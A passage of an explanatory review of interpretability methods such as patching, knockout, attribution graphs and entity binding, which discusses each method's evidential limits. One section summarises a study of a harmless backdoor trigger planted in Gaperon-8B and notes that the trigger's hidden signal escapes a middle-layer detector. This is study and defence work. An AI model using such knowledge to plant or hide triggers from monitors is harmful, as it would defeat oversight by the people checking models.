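Part of a large drop may come from extra content copied from other positions rather than from the loss of the blocked source. A head's weights add up to one, so blocking one source raises the weights on the others. In the earlier example, blocking "fishing" would raise the weight on "John" from 0.09 to 0.27 and the weight on "bank" from 0.24 to 0.73. Deleting only what the head copies from "fishing", while keeping the weights as they were, avoids this problem.

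For questions the model had answered correctly, Biran and colleagues counted a knockout as effective if the answer became wrong. For questions it had answered wrongly, they counted any change in the answer's text, including a change to another wrong answer, so the success rates for the two groups are not directly comparable.

### Activation patching between two prompts

Activation patching replaces a vector in one run of the model with a vector from another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The spouse of the performer of Halo is", for which the answer is Jay-Z, Beyoncé's husband, and records the vector at "Halo" after some layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", replaces the vector at "Imagine" after the same layer with the recorded one, and checks whether the answer moves from "Yoko Ono" towards "Jay-Z".

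Repeating the patch at each layer shows when the transfer happens. If information about the title moves from "Imagine" to "is" between layers 12 and 16, a patch at "Imagine" after layer 8 should change the answer. A patch there after layer 20 should do nothing, because the information has already reached "is". Patches at "is" should have no effect at low layers and a strong effect at high ones.

Liu and colleagues use a version without a second song. They add random noise to the embedding of the subject (here, "Imagine") and copy the resulting vectors one at a time into a clean run. The effect at position i and layer ℓ is

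IE(i, ℓ) = P_clean − P_patched(i, ℓ)

where both terms are probabilities of the correct answer. If the probability of "Yoko" falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the effect is 0.4.

Patching can create states that never occur in normal use. After a patch at layer 20, the vector at "Imagine" describes "Halo", while the vector at "is" may already hold information about "Imagine". A noisy embedding doesn't correspond to any word. A fall in the probability of "Yoko" may therefore mean that the original vector carried necessary information, or only that later layers can't process the replacement. A switch to "Jay-Z" is better evidence, since general damage is unlikely to produce that answer.

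Even if swapping whole vectors cleanly switches the answer, the result doesn't show which information moved, because the two vectors differ in title, performer, year and much else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a narrower patch that exchanges the strengths of two concept directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had picked soccer as its sport, exchanging the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions made it answer "Rugby". Doing the same with the directions for Lennon and another musician would test the role of the bridge entity more directly than swapping whole vectors.

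### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching to study questions that a model answers incorrectly even though it can recall both facts. They record the vector at one position after a high layer, such as layer 20. They then rerun the same prompt, insert the vector at the same position after a lower layer, such as layer 5, and run the remaining layers. Layers 6 to 20 therefore process the vector a second time. If the position is "Imagine", attention at "is" can also use the results of the higher layers from layer 6 upwards.

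If the model had identified Lennon too late for the remaining layers to recall his wife, we would expect the repair to correct the answer. But the extra processing might help for some other reason, and layer 6 never received such a vector in training. The repair shows that the layers from 6 onward can reach the answer from that vector, but not why the first attempt failed.

### Searching over many layers

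Biran and colleagues counted a wrong answer as repairable if any pair of source and target layers produced the right one. By that criterion, back-patching repaired up to 66% of wrong answers. But a 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs in which the target is below the source, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. Suppose each pair had only a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success among N pairs would be

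1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

which is 39% for 496 pairs and 96% for 3,160. Neighbouring pairs usually have similar effects, so the attempts are not independent and the true inflation should be smaller. Still, if "Yoko Ono" was already the model's second choice, many kinds of disturbance could push it to first place.

The same criterion explains why back-patching kept 100% of the correct answers correct. Some of the hundreds of pairs barely change the computation, so at least one will almost always leave a correct answer intact. The 100% figure doesn't show that any single pair would preserve every correct answer.

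Patchscopes studies can involve an even larger search. For each source layer, Biran and colleagues tried every target layer, generated three texts for each, and counted a single match as a success. With 32 target layers, each source layer has 96 chances to produce a match.

A good control would run the same search in a setting where it could succeed only through chance or general disturbance. The researcher could insert vectors from unrelated questions and count how often the right answer still appears. Alternatively, the researcher could choose in advance a wrong answer to which the unpatched model gives about the same probability as the right one, and count how often the search produces it. If the real search repaired 50% of the errors and the control 20%, only the 30-point difference would support an explanation based on the vector's content.

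A researcher could also choose the best pair of layers on half the questions and test it on the other half. This would show whether back-patching is useful in practice, which Biran and colleagues don't claim. But the result could understate the effect, because different questions may need different pairs of layers.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such problems to a well-known 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and they recommend testing each finding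 against explicit alternatives.

### Attribution graphs

The other methods test positions and layers that a researcher has chosen. An attribution graph maps the whole computation for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, that reproduces their output from features, only a few of which are active at once.
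2. Run the prompt and freeze all attention weights at the values they took. Add an error term for whatever the substitute misses, so that the output matches the original exactly.
3. Calculate the direct influence of each feature on every later one. With attention frozen, this is the strength of the source feature multiplied by a fixed weight.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little, then test the remaining ones by changing those features in the original model.

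For the Lennon prompt, the graph might connect features for the song to features for Lennon, and connect those to features at "is" that make "Yoko" more likely. Unlike a knockout, the graph would provide a hypothesis about what each intermediate step represents.

The substitute may produce the same output through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The predictions became much less accurate many layers above a change. They also usually tried several layers in their tests and kept the one with the largest effect, which raises the search problem again. On a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not explain why the model refused.

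Freezing attention is a larger limitation for studying movement between positions. The graph can show that content about Lennon moved from "Imagine" to "is", but not why a head at "is" attended to "Imagine". Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

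Kamath and colleagues filled in that step with their feature-pair method, which showed that the relevant heads attend to features that mark a correct answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses a related method to divide attention scores in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B among small sets of interpretable directions.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely by breaking them into parts. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its priorities over the past year towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because researchers increasingly need interpretability to understand and catch misaligned behaviour.

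## Where in the network information moves, and through which tokens

Every layer of a transformer has attention heads, so information could move between positions at any depth. When researchers test the layers separately, they often find that an answer depends on transfers in only some of them. The transfers that join the pieces of a single word are among those in the lowest layers.

### Joining the pieces of a word

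If a tokenizer cuts "table" into "ta" and "ble", the embedding at "ble" contains nothing about "ta". The model has to combine the two pieces before it can treat them as a word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this step in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They took 8,933 English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split each in two. Near the top of the network, they compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word, using their similarity to measure how well the model had reassembled the word.

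Some ways of splitting a word into tokens work much better than others. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts much the same next words as after "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word.

To locate the transfer, Busigin and Pinter paired words that share their last piece. The model reassembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but does badly with "error" from "err" and "or". They copied one layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and measured how far the final vector moved towards "poor". Doing this at the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap, and no other single component had a larger effect.

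They then repeated the test with ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", using a measure that suits both these and split words. The same patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary pairs. Attention at this layer therefore also moves information between separate words, but its effect is about eight times as large between parts of one word.

Attention brings a weak signal about a word's first piece, mostly through three heads, and the MLP merges that signal with the piece already there. For words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%.

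Words split into more pieces need more layers to combine. The vector at the last piece was 80% of the way to representing the whole word by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Each middle piece reads information about the first piece and passes it on over two or three layers, starting about one layer higher for each step along the word. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle pieces of five-piece words, similarity to the intact word fell by up to 21%. The last piece can also read the first directly, which may be why six pieces don't take three times as many layers as two.

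Busigin and Pinter found this same division between attention and the MLP in all twelve models they tested. Models with rotary position encoding needed one to five layers, and models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. They suggest that rotary encoding makes it easier for a head to find the previous token, but they haven't tested this. Their method needs an intact word for comparison, so it can't cover the rare names and technical terms that a tokenizer always splits.

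### Three steps in recalling a fact

With its pieces joined, a name can serve to look up facts. Geva and colleagues traced this with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They describe three steps:

1. **Enrichment.** In the early and middle layers, the vector at the last token of the subject ("Music") fills up with facts about the subject.
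2. **Relation.** Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. **Extraction.** In the middle and upper layers, attention heads at the last token read the subject's vector and write out the requested attribute.

The study measured enrichment by applying the logit lens to the last subject token and calculating the share of the top 50 words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the MLP outputs at that position in ten early layers of GPT-2 reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Most of the added facts therefore come from the MLPs' weights rather than from other tokens.

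Attention knockout showed that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject, regardless of which comes first in the sentence. Blocking the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at lower layers.

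For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output at the last token ranked the eventual answer above every other word in at least one layer. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject vector, so the heads were not just copying that vector's most prominent word. Extraction also depended on enrichment, becoming up to 50% less frequent when Geva and colleagues gave the heads subject vectors from early layers. In about 30% of extractions in GPT-2, a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, and these heads were mostly in layers 24 to 45.

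Extraction still occurred for 30.2% of prompts when attention to the subject was blocked, which doesn't fit the three steps neatly. A head that can't attend to "Beats Music" shouldn't be able to retrieve its owner. The words after the subject may already contain information that identifies it, or the relation alone may make some answers likely.

### Adding up separate clues

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found evidence that the relation contributes to the answer on its own. They worked mainly with the open research model Pythia-2.8b and prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each head's output by the token it came from, then calculated how much each part raised the score of every possible answer.

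Some heads (subject heads) read mostly from "Colosseum" and raised the scores of related words, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others (relation heads) read mostly from "country of" and raised the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads did both, and the MLPs also raised the scores of many countries. If the subject heads add 3 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain", "Italy" has the highest total, 5 points, even though each group raised another word just as much.

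Geva and colleagues describe a third step in which the last token uses the relation to pick the right fact out of the subject's vector. But Chughtai and colleagues found that subject heads often extract the same facts whatever the question. One head still raised the model's score for "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The relation can influence where these heads attend, so the model may partly select facts as well as add up separate evidence for the answer.

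The data set was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten predictions. Chughtai and colleagues also saw early signs that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. Their method of crediting source tokens works best on short prompts, because in longer ones a token may hold information from other tokens.

### Differences between model families

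Most of this evidence comes from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from four families on 100 facts that each model knew. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, which made the model lose the answer. They then restored the clean output of either attention or the MLP at a single layer and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

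At the last subject token, restoring the early MLPs helped most in the main GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen2.5 models, restoring early attention also had a strong effect. The DeepSeek models in the study were versions of Qwen or Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They mostly behaved like the models they were built from, so the early-attention pattern seems to come from Qwen rather than from the DeepSeek training.

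A further test by Choe and colleagues gave a conflicting result. They restored the subject's whole vector but kept one component at its noisy value, at the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovery was lost.

| Model | Loss without clean attention | Loss without clean MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
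| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues argue that the information bypassed the blocked attention through other routes. When they zeroed attention in five consecutive early layers, the Qwen models did lose many of the words related to the subject. But the table also shows that MLPs remain essential in Qwen, so it is safer to conclude that these models rely on both early attention and MLPs than that attention has replaced the MLPs.

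There are exceptions within families too. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the zeroing test, and one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. Nobody has established the cause. Choe and colleagues explored whether the way tokenizers split names could explain the difference. Attention at the last subject token can bring in only earlier text, often the rest of the name, so the models may differ partly because of how they join word pieces.

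### Mental arithmetic at the last token

In factual recall, the model does much of its processing at the subject's tokens before the last token attends to them, but simple arithmetic needs far less of this early processing. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) investigated how little communication between tokens Llama-3-8B needs to answer prompts such as "42 + 20 − 15 =" without writing out any steps. Each number up to 100 is a single token in this model, so it doesn't have to combine several tokens to represent one number.

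They reduced the model's 32 layers, which they number from 0 to 31, to three stages:

1. **Waiting (layers 0 to 14).** No token receives information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt.
2. **Transfer (layers 15 and 16).** The last token can attend to every token. Each of the others can attend only to itself and to the marker that begins the text.
3. **Computation (layers 17 to 31).** The last token, too, can attend only to itself and the opening marker.

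The difficult part was making tokens wait without damaging them. Mamidanna and colleagues replaced each token's vector at the end of the waiting stage with an average:

x̃_t = average of x_t over prompts x′ that have the same token at position t

The prompts in the average have the same operators but different numbers elsewhere. For "20" in the example, the average preserves the information that 20 is the second number in a sum of this form, but contains nothing about 42. The reduced model therefore can't have added 42 and 20 at that position. Simpler replacements failed completely, including the raw embedding and a version in which each token attended only to itself and the opening marker from the start. So the early layers do necessary work during the wait, such as processing what kind of problem this is, but that work doesn't depend on the other numbers.

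Mamidanna and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also got right. Faithfulness was 0.995 on sums of the form A + B + C. Performance collapsed with one more layer of waiting and was also poor with fewer than two layers of transfer.

The unmodified model seems to use the same two layers. Blocking its last token from reading the other tokens at layer 15 alone sharply reduced accuracy on every task, and blocking it at layer 16 reduced accuracy on all but two. With 59 of the 64 heads in these layers removed, the reduced model still got 95.5% of the A + B + C answers right. Three of the five remaining heads attended to the first, second and third numbers respectively. In both versions of the model, the logit lens began to show the right answer clearly around layer 24, several layers after the last token had received the numbers.

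How well the reduced model did depended heavily on the form of the question.

| Prompt | Accuracy of full Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness of reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Word problem about cookies, adding A and B | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| Python program that prints A + B | 0.999 | 0.001 |

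The sum in the cookie problem is no harder, and the full model almost always solves it. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that understanding a story or a program requires further components, which they did not identify. The pattern was also weaker in two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In these, the waiting could last at most about 11 layers before performance suffered, and the transfer had to be longer. Mamidanna and colleagues chose nine layers of waiting, followed by seven of transfer in Pythia and eight in GPT-J, but these reduced versions reproduced only 62% and 65% of the correct additions, respectively.

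For plain sums, the result shows that adding A and B at an earlier token is unnecessary, but it doesn't prove that the full model never does so. The long wait also doesn't carry over to factual questions, where enrichment at the subject begins in the early layers and a name in several pieces has to be joined first. Mamidanna and colleagues contrast their finding with work on two-step factual questions that found an intermediate answer forming at an earlier token. The study did not test models such as Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into digits and would presumably have to join them before transferring whole numbers.

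### When earlier tokens stop mattering

A long final stage in which the last token needs little from the others also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three 32-layer models "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vector at "Italy" with one for "France". The swap changed the answer to "Paris" when made in the lower layers, but in roughly the top third the models still answered "Rome", which suggests that the last token already had the information it needed.

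They also froze the earlier tokens, so that all higher layers read the vectors those tokens had at some middle layer. On the capitals questions, freezing them for the top half of the network did no harm. Results varied more when models had to find an answer in a paragraph. Llama2-7B did as well as usual if the freeze began at layer 20 and Yi-6B if it began at layer 25, but in Mistral-7B the tokens could be frozen only for the last couple of layers. Replacing the earlier vectors with random ones was more damaging, especially for summaries. A model writing a summary has to go back to the text for each new word, so it makes sense that it would need the earlier tokens in more layers.

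The arithmetic results of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz partly match those of Mamidanna and colleagues. Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, did about as well as usual when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the earlier tokens from layer 16, close to the depth of the transfer in Llama-3-8B. But when they removed the upper attention blocks, its accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they started from. Mamidanna and colleagues had always let tokens attend to the opening marker, because blocking it badly hurt performance. Llemma's accuracy may therefore have collapsed partly because tokens lost this default target for attention, rather than because they lost access to the numbers.

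### Commas and periods as relays

So far, the last token has mostly read information directly from the words that supplied it. It can also read from a relay token, which gathers information from earlier text and holds it for later positions. A comma is well placed to be a relay because it comes after the phrase it closes and can read all of it. A later token can then read one position instead of several.

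Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found such relays in short stories about two people. One loves parties and the other hates them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". In Pythia-2.8b, the heads that retrieved the person's attitude attended mainly to the comma at the end of "John hates parties,".

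To find out what information the comma held, Tigges and colleagues took the values that heads read from a story with the opposite attitudes and patched them into the original. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't shift attention away from the altered tokens. They measured the gap between the scores for "excited" and "nervous".

| What they patched | Change in the score gap |
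|---|---|
| The phrases and their commas | −75% |
| The phrases only | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

The commas thus mattered about as much as all the words before them. Relays also mattered relatively more as distance grew. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text about hats and bicycles into a version with periods after the phrases. With no extra text, patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. Tigges and colleagues suggest that relays may matter still more in long inputs, but 22 tokens is very short by current standards.

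They found a similar effect in real film reviews. In reviews that the model had classified correctly, deleting the direction that represents sentiment from every token cut accuracy from 100% to 62%. Deleting it only at commas cut accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much, although they had not specifically selected reviews whose commas end a phrase expressing an opinion. Deleting random directions changed almost nothing.

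Some models rely on punctuation much less than others. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models on small logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they zeroed either the vectors at periods and question marks or the vectors at all other tokens. In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the answer in five of 12 layers. This held in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in no layers in Gemma.

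Even the GPT-2 figure is weaker evidence for relays than it appears, because the question mark ends the example puzzle and the last token has to hold the answer in the upper layers anyway. The periods are better evidence. They were necessary but not sufficient in GPT-2's first five layers. Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the vector at the first period with one from another puzzle. In the DeepSeek model, answers matched the other puzzle about 20% of the time for swaps at most layers but about 60% for swaps at layer 4, so the period seems to carry the sentence's content at that layer. The swap had little effect on Gemma.

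Deleting punctuation from the text itself is a weaker test, because it also changes what the model has to interpret. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowered performance, and took this as a sign that such tokens store context.

### What a cache of separators retains

If punctuation summarizes the text before it, a model should be able to discard many of the other tokens. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without retraining it, by letting each token read only the first few tokens of the text, the nearest 256 or so, and every earlier separator, such as a comma, period or line break.

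On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model scored 77.2% with 47% of the usual key-value cache, compared with 77.8% with the full cache. It scored 70.9% when it used a similar amount of cache but kept recent tokens instead of the distant separators. Keeping tokens at fixed intervals also worked worse than keeping separators. Separators therefore carry something useful that an arbitrary sample of tokens doesn't.

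This is far from showing that separators alone are enough. A school problem and its solution often fit within 256 tokens, so the eight worked examples at the start of the prompt were probably much of what the model could reach only through separators. A needle test is more demanding because the needle can lie far back in the text. Chen and colleagues report that their method found the needle in most cases, while the method without distant separators could not do the task.

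Making a model attend more to relay tokens may not help, even though retaining them does. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tested the idea that information crosses long texts in a chain of short hops between function tokens, which are usually only two to five tokens apart. The intervention raised attention to function tokens by 16% to 24%, but three of four models showed none of the improvement that the idea predicts. In the most favourable case, OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This is evidence against a simple chain in which more attention to the relays improves transmission. It doesn't rule out relays, because a trained model may already attend to them about as much as is useful.

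### A trigger that bypasses the relays

Information can take an indirect route without passing through other tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during training. When an English prompt ends with three particular Latin words (nine tokens), the model continues in French.

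Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the three-word trigger into the last token, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The order of the pieces within each word matters much more than the order of the words. Five of the six word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and reversing the words completely worked 70% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model first joins the pieces of each word and then adds up the three words at the last token.

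The "detour" happens inside the vector of the last trigger token. Through most of the middle and later layers, classifiers trained to tell French from English classify this vector as English, although it still carries the trigger's signal. The final layer's MLP then turns the signal into French, accounting for about 62% of the effect. From layer 28 onward, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens changed almost nothing, while corrupting the last one removed the French.

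Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's ordinary direction for French, but the evidence for this is weak because they could not find a stable French direction in layers 16 to 29. The classifiers' failure still matters for security, since a defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss this trigger. The study may have found no relays because the trigger always came at the very end of the prompt, so its last piece was already in the position that predicts the next word. If more text followed the trigger, the signal would have to reach that position from further away, and the study did not trace that case.

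## How models find which attribute belongs to which entity

Most of the transfers described so far involve a single subject. When a text mentions several people or things, the model also has to keep track of which fact belongs to which one. For example, "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" contains two names, and the model has to copy the one that goes with "pie" to the last token.

Binding is the internal record of which entity goes with which attribute. The model's weights can supply the owner of a well-known company, but not Ann's taste in food, which appears only in this text. The vectors at the text's tokens therefore have to hold the record, and because the question comes later, the record has to work for any question. Under the causal mask, the vector at "pie" can hold information about Ann, but the vector at "Ann" can't hold information about the pie.

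### Labels shared by the members of a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, told models, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same binding ID, an abstract label that doesn't depend on the words. "Alice" and "France" would carry label 0, while "Bob" and "Thailand" would carry label 1. To answer, the model would find the country with the same label as "Bob" and recall its capital.

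They tested this on LLaMA-30b by swapping vectors between texts. If the vector at "France" holds only a country and a label, then replacing it with the vector for the first country in another text, say Italy, should make the model place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok. The swaps worked as predicted for both names and countries.

The label should also work at any position the vector occupies. Rotary encoding adds position inside each attention calculation, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a vector's apparent position without altering the vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names hardly affected the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, which was part of a general bias toward whichever country came later.

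The simplest way to combine a word and a label is to add them:

vector at a name = f_E(name) + b_E(label)

vector at a country = f_A(country) + b_A(label)

Feng and Steinhardt couldn't measure the label vectors directly, so they estimated the difference between two labels by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second swaps the labels without changing the words. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text.

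| Labels exchanged at | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of labels made the model match nearly everyone with the other person's city. Swapping both sets restored the original answers. This rules out general damage, because two kinds of damage wouldn't cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

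The labels also carry over between tasks. With three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from other kinds of text. Accuracy was 71% with labels from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 33% for guessing. Labels from a text that lists all the names before all the countries gave 87%, so a binding ID doesn't simply mark words that share a sentence.

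Two of their results limit the account. When they moved two label vectors close together in LLaMA-13b, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between two people. In a multiple-choice task, Tulu-13b used no separate labels and instead merged each option's letter with its text at the end of the option.

### Lookbacks: matching two copies of a label

Binding IDs describe what the vectors contain, but not how the model gets from the question to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that process and found the same pattern at several stages, which they call a lookback:

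1. A token carries an ordering label, such as "first character", which records its place among words of the same kind.
2. Attention copies the label to a token that holds content the model may need later. This copy is the address, and the content beside it is the payload.
3. Attention also copies the label to a later token, such as the last token of the prompt. This copy is the pointer.
4. A head at the later token forms its query from the pointer, finds the key that matches it at the address, and copies the payload forward.

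In a lookback, the label has to be copied both to the position that holds the information and to the position that later retrieves it. An induction head needs only one such copy, because the repeated word itself supplies the query.

Prakash and colleagues used short stories about what characters know. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. One question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. Another is what he believes Carla's cup contains, and the correct answer is then "unknown" unless the story says that Bob could watch her. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, answered 95% of such questions correctly when neither character could see the other.

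The model uses one lookback to find the label of the right drink, then a second to fetch the word for the drink from that label.

| Layers | What the vectors hold |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" hold the labels "first character" and "first object" |
| 33–38 | "Beer" holds copies of both labels as an address, with its own label, "first drink", as the payload |
| 34–52 | The last token holds "first drink", which it got by matching Bob and the bottle |
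| 56 onwards | The last token holds the word "beer" |

These ranges come from separate experiments, so they overlap, but the stages have to happen in this order.

The best evidence comes from a patch that produces an unexpected answer. The original prompt asks about Carla's cup, and the answer is "coffee". In a second prompt, Carla comes first in the story and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first. When they copied it at layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, because the vector already held that word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. A vector that holds the label "first drink" explains this, because beer is the first drink in the original story.

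Another test checked whether the label goes to two places. When Prakash and colleagues swapped the labels at the characters and objects while holding the vectors at the drinks fixed, the answer switched to the other drink. When they let the vectors at the drinks update as well, the answer stayed the same because the pointer and the address both changed and still matched.

When the story says that Bob can observe Carla, a third lookback connects that sentence to the question. Patching the sentence alone changed the answer only up to about layer 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, changing the answer required both patches, as expected if a pointer and an address have to match. Prakash and colleagues think the payload is the label of the observed character, but two-character stories aren't enough to determine whether they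 are right.

The same stages appear in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. All three models are good at the task, and the tests used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so the lookbacks explain how models succeed better than why they fail. Many smaller models do badly. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 72% right without the sentence about who can see whom, and 31% with it. With three characters, even the large models could not reliably solve the version in which characters observe one another.

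### Three mechanisms, three different answers

Two or three pairs are a mild test of a labelling scheme. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that ordering labels become unreliable in the middle. They describe three mechanisms that work together:

- **Positional:** the model looks for the group with a certain place in the list, such as the second. This is the ordering label again, and it has nothing to do with exact token positions.
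- **Lexical:** the model looks for the word bound to the one in the question, such as whatever goes with "Ann".
- **Reflexive:** the model follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

In normal use, all three lead to the same word. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts like this one.

| | List | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
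| Second prompt | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They ran both prompts and copied the last token's vector from the second run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism would produce a different result.

| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Match in the original list | Predicted answer |
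|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | The group with "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | The token "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |

If the patch had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism necessary for some questions. For "What does Ann love?", the answer "pie" comes after "Ann" in the context, so the vector at "pie" can contain a copy of "Ann" for a later head to match. For "Who loves pie?", the answer "Ann" comes before "pie", so the vector at "Ann" contains nothing about pie for a later head to match. An ordering label would still work, since "Ann" can carry "second" without any information about pie, but that label is unreliable in a long list.

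The model works around this in three steps. The vector at the first "pie" takes in a pointer to "Ann", which is possible because "Ann" comes earlier. When "pie" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer from the first "pie" to the second, and then to the last token. An attention head at the last token matches the pointer to "Ann" and copies the name.

Attention knockout experiments provide evidence that models use this route. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and to the token just after that occurrence. Blocking this attention at layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6% on questions that need the reflexive route. On questions where the lexical route is available, the model still got 90% right when attention from the word in the question to all the listed entities was blocked at every layer.

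The patched vector might have contained the word "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the original. Patching at the layer used in the main experiment did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer higher did. The vector therefore holds a pointer at the lower layer, which can't retrieve "cod" from a text that doesn't contain it, and holds the word itself by the next layer.

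### What happens in a list of twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the main test on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using one or two of their tasks. They ran all ten tasks on two of the models. The tasks cover facts such as which object is in which box and who played which instrument.

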